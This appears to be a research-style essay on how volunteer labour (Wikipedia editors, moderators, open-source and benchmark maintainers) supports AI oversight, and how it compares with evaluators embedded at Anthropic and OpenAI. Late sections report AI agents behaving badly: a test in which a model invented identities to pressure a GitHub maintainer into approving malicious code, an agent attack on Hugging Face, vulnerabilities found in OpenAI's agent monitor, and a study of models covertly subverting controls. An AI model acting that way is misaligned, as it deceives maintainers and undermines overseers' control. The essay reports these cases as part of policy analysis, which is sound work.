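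Volunteers have succeeded against website owners by taking their work elsewhere. When the editors of Wikitravel left to start Wikivoyage, the license allowed them to take the text with them. But publishing work openly makes it hard for volunteers to favor one AI developer over another. People who wrote conversations for OpenAssistant helped an open project, but any closed company could also download those conversations.

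Volunteers have more power when they withhold moderation than when they withdraw their text, because a company can keep using old answers indefinitely but needs new moderation to remove new spam. Stack Overflow's moderators gained more by striking than anyone did by deleting answers. Their strike began in June 2023 and ended that August, after the company negotiated new rules for removing AI-written answers.

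Strikes by people who do the checking can fail too. In June 2023, moderators closed thousands of Reddit forums to protest new charges for access to the site's data. Reddit defended the charges partly by pointing to AI developers' use of the data. It kept the charges and warned moderators that it could replace them if their forums stayed closed. The timing may have hurt the moderators, since Reddit was preparing to sell shares and wanted to show investors that it could charge for data.

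Li and colleagues think that Reddit would struggle to replace its moderators altogether, because they know their communities well. They found that the most active 10% in their sample did 68% of the work, so a fairly small group could have a lot of bargaining power. They note that this group might not represent everyone else.

Wikipedia's editors considered a strike in 2026, after the Wikimedia Foundation disbanded its Community Tech team. In June, Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might* reported that more than 1,000 editors had pledged support for the laid-off workers and their union. Many suggested that the most active editors should stop almost all work except removing the worst vandalism. Their dispute was with the Foundation, which had the power to meet their demands.

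A similar strike against AI companies would be harder to win. It would hurt Wikipedia's readers immediately, but a chatbot could rely on newspapers for recent events. Dozens of companies use the encyclopedia, so it isn't clear who would negotiate. Curl's month without security reports is also discouraging, since no company paid to get around it.

### Is reuse the point, or is it extraction?

White thinks volunteers should mostly welcome the reuse of their work. If a child learns how compound interest works from something an editor wrote, White doubts it matters whether the child read it on Wikipedia or heard it from a chatbot. People who publish under a free license want others to have the knowledge, and some of those others will always use it in ways the author dislikes.

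But White also calls AI companies' relationship with these communities "vampiric". White objects to companies that overload the servers, don't give credit and leave the projects weaker. White wants them to pay for the infrastructure they use and credit their sources, and suggests collective bargaining to get enforceable agreements. This seems reasonable, although the recent strikes suggest that bargaining will be difficult for people who can't withdraw what they have already given.

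Khattar and Kostakis see the same relationship as extraction. They compare it to enclosure, in which landowners fenced off fields that villagers had shared. Companies turn volunteers' work into private models worth billions, and contributors can't allow public uses while refusing corporate ones. The organization Whose Knowledge? makes a similar complaint in *Wikidata*, asking contributors, "did we sign up for this?"

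Comparing AI companies' scraping of Wikipedia to the enclosure of common land doesn't fit the text very well, since villagers lost their fields and everyone can still read Wikipedia. The comparison fits the servers and engineers' time better, because scrapers can use these up and donors pay for them. Khattar and Kostakis propose a levy on heavy commercial users, with some of the money going to smaller language editions and support for contributors. Li and colleagues had earlier suggested a tax based on how much volunteer work a company depends on. A tax based on their own estimate for Reddit would raise very little.

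Taking companies' money carries a different risk, which is that they could threaten to stop paying. Khattar and Kostakis propose limiting how much of Wikimedia's budget can come from any one company or industry. The Foundation already limits revenue from Enterprise to 30% of its total revenue. If the Foundation's other income stayed the same, Enterprise revenue could grow about tenfold before reaching that limit, and the rule would allow a single customer to supply most of it.

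### Does money spoil volunteering?

Paying contributors could backfire if it replaces their own reasons for doing the work, an effect called crowding out. Some older experiments found crowding out, including one in which payment reduced volunteers' effort. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combined 41 studies of open-source projects and similar communities to look for the effect.

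Across 11 groups of contributors, people who were paid, or who cared about money, enjoyed the work slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), the opposite of what we would expect if money drove out enjoyment. Money was also associated with more work, with a correlation of 0.32 in open-source software but only 0.05 in other settings, such as contests and citizen science. This association was stronger for actual payment than for wanting to be paid. Omidmand and Nosratabadi suggest that pay helps most when it gives people time to contribute, as a job does but a prize usually doesn't.

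These correlations can't show what happens when a volunteer starts being paid. Companies may hire the people who already enjoy the work most, which would produce the same pattern even if pay reduced their enjoyment. The researchers also tried to compare places that offered money with places that didn't, but three of their four groups without money came from one article, so they didn't count the result. They recommend following the same people before and after payment begins.

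Money could also put volunteers off if somebody else gets it. Zhang, Houtti and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 Wikidata contributors for *Working for the Invisible Machines or Pumping Information into an Empty Void?*. Eleven had no clear idea who used their work. One recalled struggling with "creating value for a multi-trillion-dollar company" while contributing to Google's maps, and another said for-profit reuse can make people hesitate. Others didn't mind not knowing, including one who found it "beautiful".

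Nobody in that study was offered money, so it doesn't test crowding out. Most of the interviewees were very active, and the study would have missed people who had quit in disgust. But it does point to a problem for Wikimedia, because some contributors want to know that their work is useful, and the most impressive evidence may be that Google uses it. Zhang and colleagues considered showing contributors only the nonprofits that use their work, but rejected the idea as unethical.

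Licensing deals raise the same problem. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that a platform's partnership with an AI company can lower volunteers' motivation when they see the platform profiting from what they gave away. This finding also comes from interviews, so it doesn't show how many people would contribute less. Uploads on Unsplash fell after people's photographs went into a training dataset, which is better evidence that some people would contribute less.

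The two effects call for different remedies. If payment itself spoiled the work, the best policy would be to leave volunteers alone. If volunteers mainly resent others being paid, it would help to spend the money on things they asked for and publish the terms of the deals. For maintainers, the evidence favors paying for their time.

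## What follows for the oversight of AI?

Paying maintainers for their time would make sense even if nobody needed to keep an eye on AI companies. But volunteers may also matter for the oversight of AI, meaning the ways that outsiders find out what a company's models do and whether its claims about them are true. The argument runs as follows:

1. Outsiders need ways to check AI systems that the developers don't control.
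2. Some of these rely on volunteers, who help to build public tests, find errors, record incidents, keep reference facts accurate and patch software.
3. The volunteers have limited time for checking things, and AI is using up more of it.
4. Oversight can therefore weaken without anyone deciding that it should.

The weak point is that the volunteers who do most for oversight are mostly not the ones who are known to be exhausted.

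### Do outsiders need checks of their own?

Some AI companies now accept that outsiders should check them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, the company lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. In October 2026, it announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

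In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have been surprising. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. By contrast, anyone who can afford the computing can rerun a public benchmark on a released model.

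Outsiders need to run their own checks even when evaluators work inside the company. Paid staff at universities, newspapers and government institutes can do some of them, so volunteers matter most for the checks these institutions don't do.

### Which volunteers matter for oversight?

A particular kind of volunteer work matters for oversight if losing it would make it harder for outsiders to discover that a developer's claim was false. Work whose loss would only make chatbots worse matters for product quality.

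| Volunteers' work | What its loss would mainly harm | Evidence that the volunteers are under strain |
|---|---|---|
| Code and questions that become public tests | Oversight | Little |
| Reports of errors in those tests | Oversight | Nobody has counted the work |
| Model flaws that hobbyists publish | Oversight | Little, and professionals probably do most of this testing |
| Records of AI incidents | Oversight | Few editors and rising hosting costs |
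| Accurate facts on Wikipedia | Product quality, and some fact-checking | Many complaints, but no count of hours |
| Security fixes in open-source software | Security | Strong at curl |
| Text, votes and recordings for training | Product quality | Stack Overflow has almost no new questions |

The best evidence of strain comes from curl, whose maintainers check AI-written reports but don't test the models that wrote them. Their fixes still limit the damage when oversight fails. AI agents act through ordinary software, so an agent that tries to get somewhere it shouldn't has fewer ways in once the flaws are fixed.

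The AI Incident Database comes closest to fitting the whole argument. If its few editors stopped, the public would lose much of its record of AI's harms without anyone deciding to end it. But this danger would exist even if all the editors were paid.

There is no documented case of tired volunteers causing oversight to fail. But people relied on SWE-bench Verified scores long before OpenAI's audit found how many of the tasks were broken, which shows how something similar could happen. Paid engineers had screened those tasks, so paying for checks doesn't guarantee that the checks are good.

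Still, the conclusion is only that oversight *can* weaken unnoticed, which is plausible. A graduate student can stop answering error reports about a benchmark without announcing it. Researchers could find out how common this is by measuring how long such reports go unanswered on public benchmarks, and whether the wait has grown since 2022.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The main paid alternative is embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company but for another organization. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to the idea in September 2026, citing the supervisors that regulators place in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access" too.

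Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the four organizations the company chose: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| | Volunteers | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
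| Access | Released models | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and records, which vary by assessor |
| Independence | No employer to please, but often undisclosed interests | Donors fund METR, while Anthropic supplies tokens and equipment | Transluce takes no fee, while OpenAI supplies computing and approves its staff |
| Right to publish | Free, unless they sign a nondisclosure agreement | No veto, but Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for redactions |
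| Continuity | No end date and no obligation | 11 weeks for the November report | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Who can dismiss them | Nobody, though a company can suspend their accounts | Anthropic | OpenAI |

METR's November report took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over 11 weeks, that is roughly 1,100 hours, far fewer than the 3,000 that bounty hunters spent on one of Anthropic's filters. But METR interviewed employees about 15 times and studied internal records of computing, staffing and AI use, which bounty hunters never see.

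The same arrangement shows how much METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Giving evaluators better access doesn't necessarily let the public see more, because evaluators who see more confidential information have more to leave out. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on a report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but redacted nothing. It had no veto over METR's November findings, yet it removed much of the evidence.

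OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce's staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. They can publish what access they asked for and whether OpenAI granted it, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

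Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for signs that models covertly subvert the controls on them. The team can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

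Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check than the other three assessments do.

Before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company and too small, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The later terms partly address the complaint about authority, since Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. But Anthropic can presumably still tell METR to leave, which a bank can't do with its government examiners. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15,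 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Despite these limits, evaluators working inside a company can find problems that volunteers can't. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, tested the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, which no member of the public could have done, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the working system, though METR hasn't verified this.

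### The case against relying on volunteers

The most serious objection is lack of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses some of the worst risks, because developers use models internally long before they release them. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo Research thinks tests of the finished model could not have caught problems like the one behind the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

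That rules volunteers out for many questions, but they are better placed than insiders to answer some others. Six evaluators in an office can't observe how a chatbot treats millions of people in hundreds of languages. Their conclusions also depend partly on benchmarks. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress rests on an index of benchmark scores, so errors in the underlying tests could mislead insiders too.

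Volunteers are also unrepresentative of the public, as are embedded evaluators. Volunteers test what interests them, and writing a funny jailbreak is more entertaining than checking whether a benefits office's software treats people fairly. But the government exercise that looked for cultural bias in nine countries shows that organizers can recruit a wider range of people.

Volunteers are also hard to hold to account. A regulator can't require a hobbyist to test a particular model by a deadline or to explain why they missed a fault. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had received and declined a job offer from the company. An anonymous person who posts a jailbreak doesn't have to disclose anything. But outsiders can often check a volunteer's work without knowing who did it, because the prompt, edit or bug report is public.

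Manipulation worries me less in the abstract than in open-source code, where there has already been a serious case.

In 2024, a Microsoft engineer found a back door in xz, a widely used compression tool. Someone had spent about two years earning the trust of its overworked maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to accept more help.

AI agents may be able to do this too. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's account of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real GitHub maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations haven't found evidence of real-world harm. This is the best reason to treat maintainers' exhaustion as an oversight problem. A maintainer who reads an agent's code and rejects it is checking an AI system, and a tired maintainer is easier to pressure into approving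 it.

### Paying to keep public tests accurate

Paying experts to maintain benchmarks is probably the best value of the proposals for oversight. A funder would pay them to recheck answers, handle error reports and publish corrections. The cost would be modest. OpenAI's three efforts on the SWE-bench family involved about 7,350 reviews by engineers. If each review took an hour, which is a guess, they would cost about $600,000 in total at the rate the Django Software Foundation offered its contractor. By comparison, METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use around $5 million in funding in 2026.

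AI companies have already paid for some of this work, but they have an incentive to look only for errors that lower their own models' scores. A developer gains nothing from finding questions where its model matched a wrong answer in the key. OpenAI, for example, audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its own model kept failing, and corrections found this way will tend to raise scores.

An independent funder could instead have reviewers check a random sample of questions, including ones that models get right. Government institutes are the obvious candidates, and the UK AI Security Institute already pays people to maintain a collection of tests. Companies could contribute to a shared fund as long as they didn't choose the reviewers or the questions. The money should also cover small benchmarks, such as tests in less widely spoken languages, which companies have little commercial reason to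 fix.

### Money and fixes for maintainers

Governments could also pay open-source maintainers. Germany already does this through its Sovereign Tech Agency, which has funded work on curl and other projects. Curl's security reports may have taken roughly 31 hours a week in spring 2026. Paying for that time at the Django rate would cost about $130,000 a year, which is very little for such widely used software.

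However, money doesn't immediately produce people who know the code. It would help most where an experienced maintainer who now does the work in the evenings could give up other paid work. Funding from AI companies threatens independence less here than it does for benchmarks, because maintainers don't score the companies' models. The risk is that maintainers will deal with their sponsor's reports before more urgent ones.

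A more demanding proposal would require anyone who uses AI to find software flaws to supply fixes or staff as well. Lawmakers could impose this, or projects could make it a condition of accepting reports. But curl's maintainers still had to check the patches that Anthropic's scanner suggested, so requiring patches could just give maintainers more to review.

Paying for the maintainers' time would work better. If each of the scanner's first 45 findings took four hours to deal with, that time would cost about $15,000 at the Django rate. A large AI company could easily afford that, but a student who had found one flaw could not pay even a small share of it, and might publish the flaw or keep quiet instead. So the duty to pay should apply only to companies that scan other people's code on a large scale.

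From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component of its product to report it to whoever maintains the component, and to share any fix it has developed. The rule covers companies that use the component in their products, so it generally wouldn't apply to an AI company that scans a project as a service.

### Disclosing which communities a model learned from

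The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks them to name large public datasets and, for web pages they collected themselves, to list the top 10% of domains by amount of material taken. Smaller companies can list fewer.

The template should reveal that a developer used a big site such as Wikipedia, but not how much the site contributed to training. It counts a public dataset as "large" if the dataset makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's pretraining text was far below that, so a developer with a similar mix wouldn't have to name it as a dataset. The developer could name Common Crawl without listing the communities whose pages are in it.

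The Commission could ask developers to name each major community source and give its share of training, the date of the copy and the number of times the model was trained on it. The developers of Soofi S published much of this information, so the request is feasible. It would add little work, since developers need most of these records to train a model. They may argue, however, that their data mix is a trade secret.

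Disclosure of training data would help oversight mainly by showing when a test is compromised. If a developer disclosed that its model had trained on Django's code and bug reports, outsiders would know to distrust the model's score on tasks made from them. Disclosure would also give volunteers better evidence in negotiations, but it can't show whether a developer needs their work, and it doesn't pay for anyone's time.

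### A shared place to report flaws

AI could also have a shared reporting channel for model flaws, like the catalog of flaws in ordinary software. Governments or an independent nonprofit could run it, and developers would have to agree to respond to reports. The software catalog shows that such a channel can work but needs secure funding. In April 2025, the catalog nearly lost its US government funding before a last-minute extension.

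Most of the cost would be in triage. If the channel received ten reports a day, as curl did for a time in October 2026, and each took two hours to assess, it would need three or four full-time staff and cost about $600,000 a year. Relying on volunteers would repeat the problem curl's maintainers have had with triage, so the channel should pay its staff from the start.

AI companies are the obvious source of the money, but the reports would be about them. A company that could threaten to withdraw its funding might influence which flaws counted as serious or how soon they became public. The AI Incident Database runs a similar risk with the sponsors it is seeking. A compulsory fee, set in advance and paid to a body whose board the companies don't choose, would make the threat of withdrawing funding much weaker.
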